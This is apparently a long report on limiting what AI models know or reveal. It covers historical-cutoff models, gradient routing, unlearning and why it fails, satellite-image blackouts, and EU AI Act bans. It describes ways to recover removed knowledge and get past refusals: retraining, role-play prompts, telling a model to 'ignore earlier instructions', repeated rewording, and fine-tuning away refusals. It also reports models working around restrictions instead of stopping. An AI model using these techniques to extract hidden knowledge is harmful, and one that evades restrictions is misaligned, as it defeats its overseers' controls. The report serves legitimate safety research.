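The model occasionally came close. In one output, it described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which resembles the idea of light quanta. Most attempts failed, and according to 张 the model usually imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

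Even the good answer is weak evidence of independent discovery. Someone who knows which puzzles led to modern physics solves part of the problem by choosing them. Luo and colleagues, who list Hla's model as GPT-1900, note that it was also fine-tuned for conversation on answers that a modern model had written freely, and such answers can carry modern ideas even if they never mention quanta.

The choice of date matters as well. *GPT-1905*, written by Hla under the username mhla, describes a companion model of the same size, 3.29 billion parameters, with a cutoff just before Einstein's papers of 1905. The five extra years of text include Max Planck's early work on quanta and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, so reaching special relativity would be a much smaller step for the later model.

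Another experiment 张 describes, by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, suggests why models have trouble with such leaps. They trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of finding the one law behind them all.

Models do better when the unknown results resemble the known ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it was exactly right and the item postdated the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. This is because when many facts appear only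 once, many others probably remain unseen, so a well-calibrated model proposes unseen ones more often.

Many of those proposals are false. If each plausible proposal has an even chance of being true, a model makes, on average, one false proposal for every true one. If the chance is 10%, it makes nine. A chemist can test ten formulas in a laboratory, but a navy that gets ten equally plausible patrol schedules from a model learns little unless it can check them.

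Uzunoglu and colleagues also draw on an earlier distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary ones, which do not. Nobody can derive a novel's publication year from general principles, for example. The port that a submarine will use next month is also mostly arbitrary, so a model needs evidence about that submarine to identify it. But a method of detecting submarines follows from physics, and a strong enough model might work it out from textbooks that no censor would think to remove. Restricting the training data is therefore better suited to keeping a model from learning a particular place or date than to keeping it from working out an invention.

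The failures in physics should not reassure anyone for long, because historical models are tiny compared with the strongest modern ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that frontier models, trained on current text, recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Levine and colleagues said in April that they were training a much larger successor to talkie and could probably collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. A more recent release, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), applies the method to Polish on a far smaller scale, with 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

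### Confining knowledge to a removable part

In principle, old text is easy to separate from new text, but a subject such as biology appears in many kinds of documents, as medicine did in Rathi and Radford's collection. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *Gradient Routing*. The developer trains on the whole collection but controls which part of the network each document can change.

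A gradient is the set of weight adjustments that a training example calls for. Gradient routing cancels some of them.

1. Before training, the developer reserves some of the network's units for unwanted knowledge and labels as many unwanted documents as possible.
2. When a labeled document comes up, the algorithm calculates the adjustments for the whole network but applies only those to the reserved part. Suppose a biology article calls for raising an ordinary weight by 0.3 and a reserved weight by 0.2. The algorithm multiplies the first change by 0 and the second by 1, so only the reserved weight moves.
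3. Ordinary documents train the rest of the network.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes that part, and may then train the remaining network briefly to repair any damage.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into a short code. They routed the digits 0 to 4 into one half of the code and 5 to 9 into the other. A second network, given only the half reserved for 5 to 9, could not properly reconstruct the digits 0 to 4, so the separation had worked.

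They also trained a small language model on children's stories and routed those that mentioned forests or trees to a reserved part of the model. Deleting that part made the model worse at forest stories, even when they had labeled only some of them. In a larger model, they routed only a short list of words related to virology. Deleting the reserved part also made the model worse at predicting the other words in virology texts.

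This last result, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, is the method's main attraction. Suppose 1,000 documents concern biology and the developer's labels miss 100 of them. With data filtering, the model still trains on those 100 and keeps what it learns from them. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the model has already begun to specialize in biology when one of the missed documents comes up. That part is active and already predicts much of the text, so a large share of the new learning happens there. Deleting it then removes much of what the model learned from the missed documents, even though nobody identified them.

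Shilov and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using a variant called selective gradient masking. They switch off the reserved part of the model when it trains on ordinary documents, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabeled documents can update the whole network. The researchers tried to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

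When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking gave a better balance between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing. In the experiment with two languages, less of the unwanted knowledge ended up in the ordinary weights of larger models. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as in a model where the researchers had suppressed it after training.

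These models are hundreds of times smaller than the strongest current ones, and nobody has shown that absorption works as well at the larger scale. Languages and biology each have their own vocabulary, which presumably helps the reserved part absorb documents the developer missed. Families' posts about sailors' homecomings have no such vocabulary, so the reserved part might not absorb a missed post, even after training on fifty labeled ones. Like a filtered model, the reduced network can also still read whatever a user supplies.

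Like filtering, gradient routing lets a developer offer a complete and a reduced version of a model, but it produces both in a single round of training, so the developer doesn't have to add material afterwards. The complete version needs protection from theft, because a thief would get the unwanted knowledge already collected in one part of the model.

### How much usefulness a boundary costs

Narrowing a model's training data can reduce its general ability more than Casper's example of a narrow job suggests, because that ability comes partly from the breadth of the data. Luo and colleagues found that, on an easy set of school science questions, the historical models talkie and TypewriterLM answered 55.8% and 43.3% correctly. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters as talkie, answered 77.4% correctly.

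Part of this gap comes from the test. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation but on the modern web. Removing questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930 roughly halved the difference between them, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Luo and colleagues found that style also matters. When they rewrote a common-sense test in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but remained well above TypewriterLM's.

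Another part of the loss comes from bad transcription. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised the figure to about 70%. Better scanning could recover some of the loss without moving the boundary.

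Restricting what a model learns makes it less useful to the extent that the boundary excludes material its users need. A 1930 cutoff excludes nearly everything a modern office worker would ask about. Leaving out one subject excludes much less, so gradient routing is the more promising of the two designs for a general assistant. Casper's argument is stronger for a program with one narrow task, because its users would not miss the excluded abilities. A developer might still have to train the model broadly to get fluent language, then remove what the task does not need.

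## Removing knowledge after training

Filtering and scoped training only help if the developer knows before training ends what the model should not learn. A navy might discover only after training that a model can state how long the navy's submarines stay on patrol. Retraining a large model without the relevant text can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlearning is meant to be a cheaper remedy, in which the developer changes the existing model's weights to remove the chosen knowledge.

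### What unlearning tries to achieve

Ideally, removing knowledge from a trained model would make it indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to mid-2026 and concludes that none of the methods it reviews achieves this.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it means to successfully remove a single fact from a model's weights. Suppose a developer removes the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the right year had been 1949, and the developer had trained the model and removed the answer in the same way, the final weights should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero.

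Developers have no retrained model to compare with, so they settle for a compromise. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write it as a sum that the algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The forgetting loss is high while the model still does well on the unwanted material, and the retention loss is high if it does badly on everything else. The algorithm multiplies the retention loss by λ, a number the developer chooses, and adds the result to the forgetting loss. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the forgetting loss by 2 and raise the retention loss by 0.5. With λ at 1, the sum would fall by 1.5, so the algorithm would make the change, but with λ at 5, the sum would rise by 0.5, so the algorithm would not make it.

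Methods differ mainly in the forgetting loss. The oldest, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on a text, whereas ordinary training lowers it. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. If the model gives the right patrol length a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22. At 1% it is 4.6, and at 0.01% it is 9.2. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can damage unrelated abilities. According to Shankar and colleagues, it moves the weights along a new path rather than retracing the steps by which the model learned the fact, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

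Negative preference optimization, or NPO, also makes the unwanted text less likely, but it is more stable than gradient ascent because it eases off as the text's probability falls below what the original model gave it. With one setting, NPO starts out pushing as hard as gradient ascent, but pushes only about 2% as hard once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal states instead of its answers. When the model processes unwanted text, RMU pushes the states in certain layers toward a random direction, so that later layers receive noise. When the model processes other text, RMU keeps the states close to what they were before unlearning. None of these methods finds where a fact is stored and erases it.

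### Knowledge that comes back

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. To test for this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated 20th-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining facts gave no clue to the test facts, any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

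The experiments mainly used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested unlearning by gradient ascent with a retention loss, by RMU, and by training on wrong answers. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on the test facts as the original model did after the same retraining. This result applies to facts learned in pretraining, in cases where unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on what it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%.

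Guessing inflates the 88% figure somewhat. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions and the unlearned one scores 61.6%, the ratio is 88%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model has regained (61.6 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 81%, of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one test with RMU, retraining still recovered much of what the researchers had tried to remove, even though accuracy on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%.

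This makes relearning more dangerous for a secret in an unlearned model than in a filtered one, where the attacker would have to supply the secret. A rival navy that knew the dates of some patrols could train an unlearned model on those dates and perhaps recover the dates of others.

For invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model through fine-tuning, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. They tried only one set of such facts, but the result suggests that tests using recently taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

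### Stress tests in 2026

Retraining requires access to the weights. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested how much an attacker could recover mainly through prompts. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3, including RMU, NPO and simNPO, a simplified form of NPO. The table shows their results on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. The worst-case column shows the model's highest accuracy under any of several attacks, and the last column shows its accuracy on 100 safe questions about closely related biology.

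| Method | Direct questions | Worst case under attack | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.1% | – | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

The unlearning methods RMU and simNPO seem to remove knowledge almost equally well when the model is asked directly, but attacks recover most of the lost accuracy after simNPO and very little after RMU. One of the attacks uses the model's weights to find effective prompts, so someone with only a chat window might recover less.

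RMU's good result against one kind of attack does not extend to retraining. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Deeb and Roger's test on a slightly newer version of Llama. The model's accuracy on biology questions was 26.7% after RMU and rose to 49.8% after retraining, compared with 64.0% for the original model.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, got a more discouraging result using only questions. They taught a small Llama model about 200 invented authors and used four unlearning methods to try to remove the facts about two of them. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely the model resembled one that had never learned about the two authors. A second model then wrote and repeatedly revised questions meant to extract those facts, for example by asking the first model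 to play a role. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses revealed something, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time.

These percentages are somewhat unreliable. An automated judge counted a response as a leak even if it gave away only a modest part of the answer, and in a check of ten responses, people agreed with the judge on seven. The experiment covered only 40 questions. Diamant and colleagues dropped a similar automated attack because its prompts sometimes gave away part of the answer, and some of Gupta and colleagues' prompts may have too. Even so, the gap between a near-perfect score on the standard measure and a leak rate close to the original model's is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

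Developers can also tell a model, in an instruction hidden from users, to act as if it did not know something. *DUET* (2026) tested this with questions about the Harry Potter novels. The instruction lowered the model's score on the targeted material from 40.0 to 4.5, but a user could raise it back to 37.6 by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. When the researchers trained a model to behave as though it always had the instruction, the same request raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The training stopped this simple attack, but that does not show that the knowledge is gone.

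### Facts that follow from other facts

Even complete removal of a fact may not be enough if the model still has other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example from an invented family. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model still has two others:

- Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
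- Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

If X's husband is Y's father, Y is probably X's child. Y could be a stepchild, but anyone who wanted to know would still make that guess.

The developer can block this route by removing the fact about the marriage. But the model may also know the same fact in reverse, that Xavier's wife is Camila, so the developer has to remove that too. Suppose Wyatt also has a sister, Nora, and the model knows that Nora's mother is Camila. This gives another route to the answer, and the developer has to remove either that fact or the fact that Nora and Wyatt are siblings. The model may also be able to infer that they are siblings from other facts, such as that they have the same father. In Wu and colleagues' data, protecting one fact could require removing more than ten.

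The researchers use the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact along with enough related facts that the model can't deduce it. They taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For each of 55 facts, they identified small sets of facts whose removal would make it impossible to deduce. They then tried four unlearning methods on one fact at a time. On average, no method could remove 80% of such a set and also keep 80% of everything else. Gradient ascent on a model with 7 billion parameters came closest, keeping 77%. Even removing 80% of a set may not be enough, because if ten facts must be removed and the method removes eight, the model may still be able to deduce the target fact using the remaining two.

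Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied the same problem in models with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters, using what the models had already learned about Harry Potter. Someone can work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that Arthur is the father of both, or that Molly is the mother of both. Removing one of the two parental links in each route is enough to block both routes. Wang and colleagues' software searches the model for routes to the unwanted fact and gives each link a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it. It then chooses the set of links with the lowest total weight that breaks every route it found.

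They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how far it had broken the routes to 100 facts. They also measured how often the model's answers to questions about nearby facts stayed the same. The results below are for one version of NPO on the larger model, Google's Gemma 4.

| What the researchers removed | Routes broken (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unwanted facts | 0.39 | 93% |
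| The unwanted facts and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| The unwanted facts and the cheapest set of links | 0.58 | 84% |

The lowest-penalty set is a compromise, since it leaves many routes at least partly open. On the other model, Qwen3.5, the method broke more of the routes but worked less well as the number of unwanted facts grew. The average score fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the routes to the additional facts.

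Family trees are an easy case because a few dozen rules cover most deductions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that can lead back to a removed fact, including recognizing a person under another name and ruling out the alternatives. *GONE* (2026) tests chains such as from a film to its director to the director's country.

Suppose a developer removes the statement that a submarine's patrols last 70 days, but the model still knows that the submarine sailed on March 3 and came home on May 12. The model or its user can calculate the length of the patrol from those dates. Even retraining from scratch without the statement, which is the ideal that unlearning tries to match, would not protect the secret, because the new model would learn the two dates as well.

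### Damage to knowledge nobody asked to remove

The retention loss is meant to protect all other knowledge, but it protects only what the developer thinks to measure. Diamant and colleagues also applied RMU to Zephyr, another small model. Its accuracy fell only from 58.7% to 57.6% on a broad test of general knowledge, but from 98% to 47% on the safe questions about closely related biology. A language model wrote those questions and no biologist checked them, but the original model answered nearly all of them correctly and the unlearned one answered fewer than half.

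Removing knowledge of dangerous microbes harms knowledge of harmless ones, as one would expect. Li and colleagues also found damage to subjects with no obvious connection to the removed ones. A model has to represent far more people, places and things than it has independent directions in its internal states, so many of their representations overlap. Suppose two representations point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9. If unlearning removes everything along the direction of the first, the second keeps only √(1 − 0.81), or 44%, of its length.

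The researchers tested this with everyday facts, medical terms and demographic groups. They removed knowledge of entities whose representations overlapped strongly with those of entities not targeted for removal. A separate model then graded answers about the untargeted entities from 0 to 1. On a Llama model, scores started at about 0.83 to 0.85 and fell by 0.33 to 0.57. Scores for demographic groups fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.28. On a Qwen model, scores fell by 0.15 to 0.36.

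To check whether the overlap was responsible, the researchers also removed the same number of entities chosen at random. Averaged over all the settings, the untouched entities then lost only 0.05, compared with 0.33 with strong overlap. Unrelated knowledge changed by about 0.08 in the overlapping case, so a general decline in the model does not fully explain the damage.

A company that accepts removal requests would normally check only whether the model had lost what the request named, and the model would pass. The damage could be accidental, or someone could cause it deliberately with requests that look legitimate. Li and colleagues suggest repairing the model afterwards, but the repair partly undoes the removal. In one test with gradient ascent, it raised the score for the damaged entities from 0.50 to 0.80, close to the original 0.84, but also raised the score for the entities meant to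 be removed from 0.38 to 0.59.

### Making removal last

Xiao and colleagues argue that relearning is easy because unlearning mostly changes a model's internal states along a few dominant directions. These directions account for most of the variation in the states and are shared by many different texts, so retraining on related text quickly reverses the changes. By their approximation, the share of a change that retraining reverses is 1 − e^(−cvt), where v is the variation along the direction of the change, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along one direction, they reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, where reversing 90% would take 1,000 steps.

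Their method therefore ignores the dominant directions when calculating the forgetting loss, so unlearning mainly changes the minor ones. By itself, this barely improved RMU's resistance to relearning on cybersecurity and biology. It worked much better when combined with two other techniques, one that makes certain layers' outputs as unrelated as possible to the original ones and one that removes widely shared directions from the weight updates.

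| Subject and method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Cybersecurity, combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Biology, combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Years of events, RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
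| Years of events, combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

These are the best results for methods that only adjust an existing model. The result for the years of events is the most relevant to keeping secrets, because those years are separate facts rather than a field of knowledge. But Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning and did not test whether clever prompts could recover the knowledge. An attacker could also retrain for longer than they did, though they argue this would bring back little along the minor directions.

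A more drastic approach is to build a new model from the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first shows that good behavior doesn't prove knowledge has been removed. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A blank model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

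A developer can therefore use an unlearned model as the teacher and a blank network as the student. The student learns what the teacher's outputs show, but the suppressed knowledge in the teacher's weights mostly does not carry over. Training a blank network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. In one version, they shrank each weight to 40% of its value and added a little random noise. More damage made the suppressed knowledge harder to relearn, but the repair took more compute.

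At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires the developer to label all of it. If the original training had cost $100 million, the method would save $20 million to $40 million, plus most of the cost of labeling. Many developers already distill large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning before distillation would add little to their costs.

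The figures come from models with about 100 million parameters that were made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. In a more realistic test on hazardous knowledge, with a Google model of 2 billion parameters, the method again slowed relearning. But the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Distillation also doesn't stop a model from deducing what was removed, because a teacher that still gives the submarine's departure and return dates will pass them on to the student.

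### Private models and public weights

If a company keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface, attackers cannot retrain it directly, and unlearning is useful against casual questions and accidental disclosure. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient for some purposes, such as keeping a model from reproducing copyrighted text under ordinary conditions, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. RMU held up well against Diamant and colleagues' attacks on biology but badly damaged related knowledge, while the methods in Gupta and colleagues' experiment leaked most of the time. A company should therefore test its own model under attack before relying on unlearning. Even a low leak rate may be too high for a military secret, because one leak is enough to reveal it.

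Unlearning is much less effective when a model's weights are public. If the developer has released the original, anyone who kept a copy still has the knowledge. Li and colleagues also cite attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning, so releasing a corrected version could draw attention to what the developer wanted to hide.

If the developer uses unlearning before the first release, attackers have no original model to compare with, but they can retrain the released one as often as they like. Xiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task can also undo unlearning unintentionally. The ordinary methods are therefore too easy to reverse. Xiao and colleagues' combination and distillation are both more promising, but experiments so far have used models far smaller than the strongest current ones. A developer who knows before training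 what to exclude would do better to filter the data, since models trained on filtered data in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments resisted far more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards.

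## Restricting what a deployed system may see and do

Filtering, scoped training and unlearning are meant to change what a model knows. Capability restriction leaves the knowledge in place and limits what the finished system does. The system can refuse to give an answer, or a supplier can withhold data or tools so that evidence doesn't reach the system. A law can penalize people who build or use the system in certain ways without changing the system itself.

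### Refusals and filters

Developers often train a model to decline certain requests and also run a separate filter that checks requests or draft answers and blocks the ones it recognizes as forbidden. Suppose the model answers 5% of the requests it should decline, and the filter misses 10% of those answers. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 0.5% of forbidden requests get an answer. The true figure would probably be higher, because a request worded to look harmless can get past both.

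OpenAI combined the two for GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images. Users might try to get around its refusals by uploading a screenshot of a forbidden request. OpenAI tested the combined system on a collection of such screenshots and reported that it met its target of refusing 100% of them. This closed one known gap, but the result doesn't measure how often the system refuses to identify faces, and it is weak evidence of how the system would handle requests that people invent later.

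In instructions published in 2024, Anthropic told its Claude models to respond as if they were "completely face blind" and never to name a person from their face. This is what Kornhauser calls disregard, since a model may be able to recognize a film star but must answer as though it could not.

The rule covers everyone, and it needs to. If a model named most people and declined only for those in witness protection, each refusal would suggest that the person was in it. Similarly, if a user asks, for each day in March, whether a submarine will sail, and the model answers "no" thirty times and declines once, the refusal reveals the date, just as silence about a genetic test can reveal a bad result. To protect one fact, a model also has to refuse many harmless questions of the same kind.

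A model that never recognizes a face can still identify someone by reading a name badge, noticing a conference banner and searching the web for the list of speakers. Developers therefore also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid building facial recognition databases without people's consent. They also forbid inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

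AI systems seem to refuse other kinds of identifying inference less often. Claude Fable 5.2 could not have identified so many anonymous reviewers in Iyyer's experiment if it had refused most such requests, and the models that placed photographs to within a kilometer were not refusing either. Developers have some reason to allow these requests. A journalist checking a video of an air strike and a stalker looking for someone's street may ask the same question about the same kind of picture, and the system has no reliable way to tell them apart.

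A determined user can also keep rewording a forbidden request. If a model refuses 98% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, 35 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of an answer. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for this and close the account. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the filter and fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

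### The American limit on pictures of Israel

Withholding data works differently, because a system cannot repeat what it never received. Governments have long tried this with satellite images.

American companies need a license to sell such images. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, restricts these licenses for only one country, Israel. Images of Israel may be "no more detailed or precise than" those available from other commercial sources (Brothers, 2020, *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, a government briefing). According to the radio station Michigan Public (2023), the limit was a resolution of 2 meters for more than two decades, and no such rule protects the United States itself.

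At a resolution of 2 meters, each pixel covers a square 2 meters on a side, so an ordinary car takes up about two pixels. At 0.4 meters, it takes up about 50.

The limit also blurred images of Gaza, which inconvenienced archaeologists and others. Commercial images of the rest of the world had reached a resolution of about half a meter by the 2000s. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* shows the same part of Gaza City in a blurred American image from 2020 and a much sharper one taken by the European company Airbus in 2022.

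In July 2020 the US Commerce Department changed the limit on satellite images of Israel to 0.4 meters because foreign companies were already selling images that sharp, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. The amendment had always tied the American limit to what others sold. It could delay public access to detailed images of Israel, but once foreign companies offered them, holding American companies to blurrier ones hid very little.

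### A blackout that other suppliers filled

In 2026 the United States tried a much broader restriction. On February 28 it and Israel attacked Iran. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) traces how Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land once a day, then cut off its customers in stages. On March 6 it began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to fourteen days and the area to all of Iran. On April 4 it indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region, with case-by-case exceptions. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the pictures to target allied personnel and civilians.

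The government had asked, but not ordered, all satellite imagery providers to do the same, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. American licenses let the government make a company withhold images, a power known as shutter control, but according to CJR the government has never formally used it. It may not need to, since it is these companies' largest customer. Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, said it was following its own policies. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported that both companies were already delaying or blocking images in March.

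The United States has also withheld images from a country it was helping. In 2025, when President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US had bought.

The 2026 blackout probably kept little from Iran. CJR reports no evidence that Iranian forces had been using pictures from American companies. Iran had its own satellite images, and several news organizations reported that it also received imagery from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), summarizing a New York Times opinion piece, quotes Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, who doubts that the restrictions worked. He said that when American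 companies stopped selling, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

Journalists and aid organizations lost more. In the first days of the war, commercial images helped reporters show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. After the blackout began, The Washington Post had to assess damage to American bases largely from pictures that Iranian media had published. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how the newspaper located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against images from Copernicus, the European Union's civilian satellite program. The Post found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. Some critics suspect that the government also wanted to hide embarrassing news, but the blackout only slowed the reporting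 and made it less precise.

Washington then asked the EU in May to delay images from the substitute, Copernicus, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). In July the Council of the EU (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for data from two types of Copernicus satellite over part of the Gulf of Oman. That same month, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, though in November Militarnyi still described access as only partly restored.

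Each additional supplier makes images harder to withhold, because every supplier has to agree. If ten suppliers can photograph a port and each independently has a 90% chance of honoring a request to withhold the pictures, the chance that all ten will is about 35%. A hostile supplier would not honor the request. Cutting customers off also gives them a reason to find or build alternatives. After Ukraine's access was suspended, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. The United Arab Emirates already has five radar satellites that Washington cannot switch off, although Kelevitch points out that it built them with a Finnish company, so they may still depend on European export rules.

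### What a delay can protect

A short delay in releasing pictures may be enough if the target moves. A warship traveling at 15 knots covers nearly 670 kilometers in a day, so yesterday's picture is little help in aiming at it. Delay does less to protect a fuel depot, which doesn't move and already appears in older pictures. Sam Lair, who studies nuclear proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite one does. His distinction seems right, because withholding pictures for longer mainly hides what happened, which matters more to investigators than to someone aiming a weapon.

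A delay could also help protect a missile submarine. An ordinary satellite photograph does not show a boat deep under water, but daily pictures of its pier reveal, to within a day or so, when it left. If the pictures come out two weeks late, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be 3,100 kilometers away by then. A hunter who depended on them would miss the chance to follow it out of port, though a rival navy with its own satellites would still have that chance.

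The location and timing of a restriction can also reveal information. The Council's decision lists the coordinates of its zone in an annex. If a government blacked out one pier for one week, observers would know where and when to look. Blacking out a whole coast all year would reveal much less, but it would also hide more from people with good reasons to look. CJR notes that a 2020 change to the American rules limits restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". This limit helps public scrutiny but makes each restriction more informative to an adversary.

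### Limiting an AI system's files and tools

The people who deploy an AI system can decide which files and tools it gets. A shipyard might give its assistant the purchase orders but not the crew's leave calendar, so that it can't combine the two and work out when a submarine will sail. But a user who has the calendar can paste it into the conversation, and the assistant can then work out the date.

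The effect of withholding a tool depends on where the evidence is. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to name forum users could not have searched for them without web access, but Fable 5.2 did not need web access to name its reviewers.

Systems also need limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models, in tests and internal use, had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Telling a system not to open the leave calendar is therefore much weaker protection than keeping the calendar on a computer the system cannot reach.

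### What the European Union forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. Three of the bans concern ways of finding out facts about people.

| Banned practice | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|
| Using AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting face pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Collecting pictures of one particular person is not "untargeted" and so falls outside this ban |
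| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Systems intended for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data (such as their face or voice) to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and some police work |

The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the penalty rules since August 2, 2025. National authorities enforce the bans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

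Two of these bans depend on what evidence a system uses as well as on what it infers. An employer may not use software that judges from a worker's face or voice whether she is angry. But under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers only biometric data, so Article 5 does not stop the employer from using software to judge her mood from the wording of her emails. Similarly, the ban on systems that guess a man's religion from his face does not cover systems that guess it from his posts. AutoProfiler, for example, inferred sensitive attributes from written text. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may still forbid such uses.

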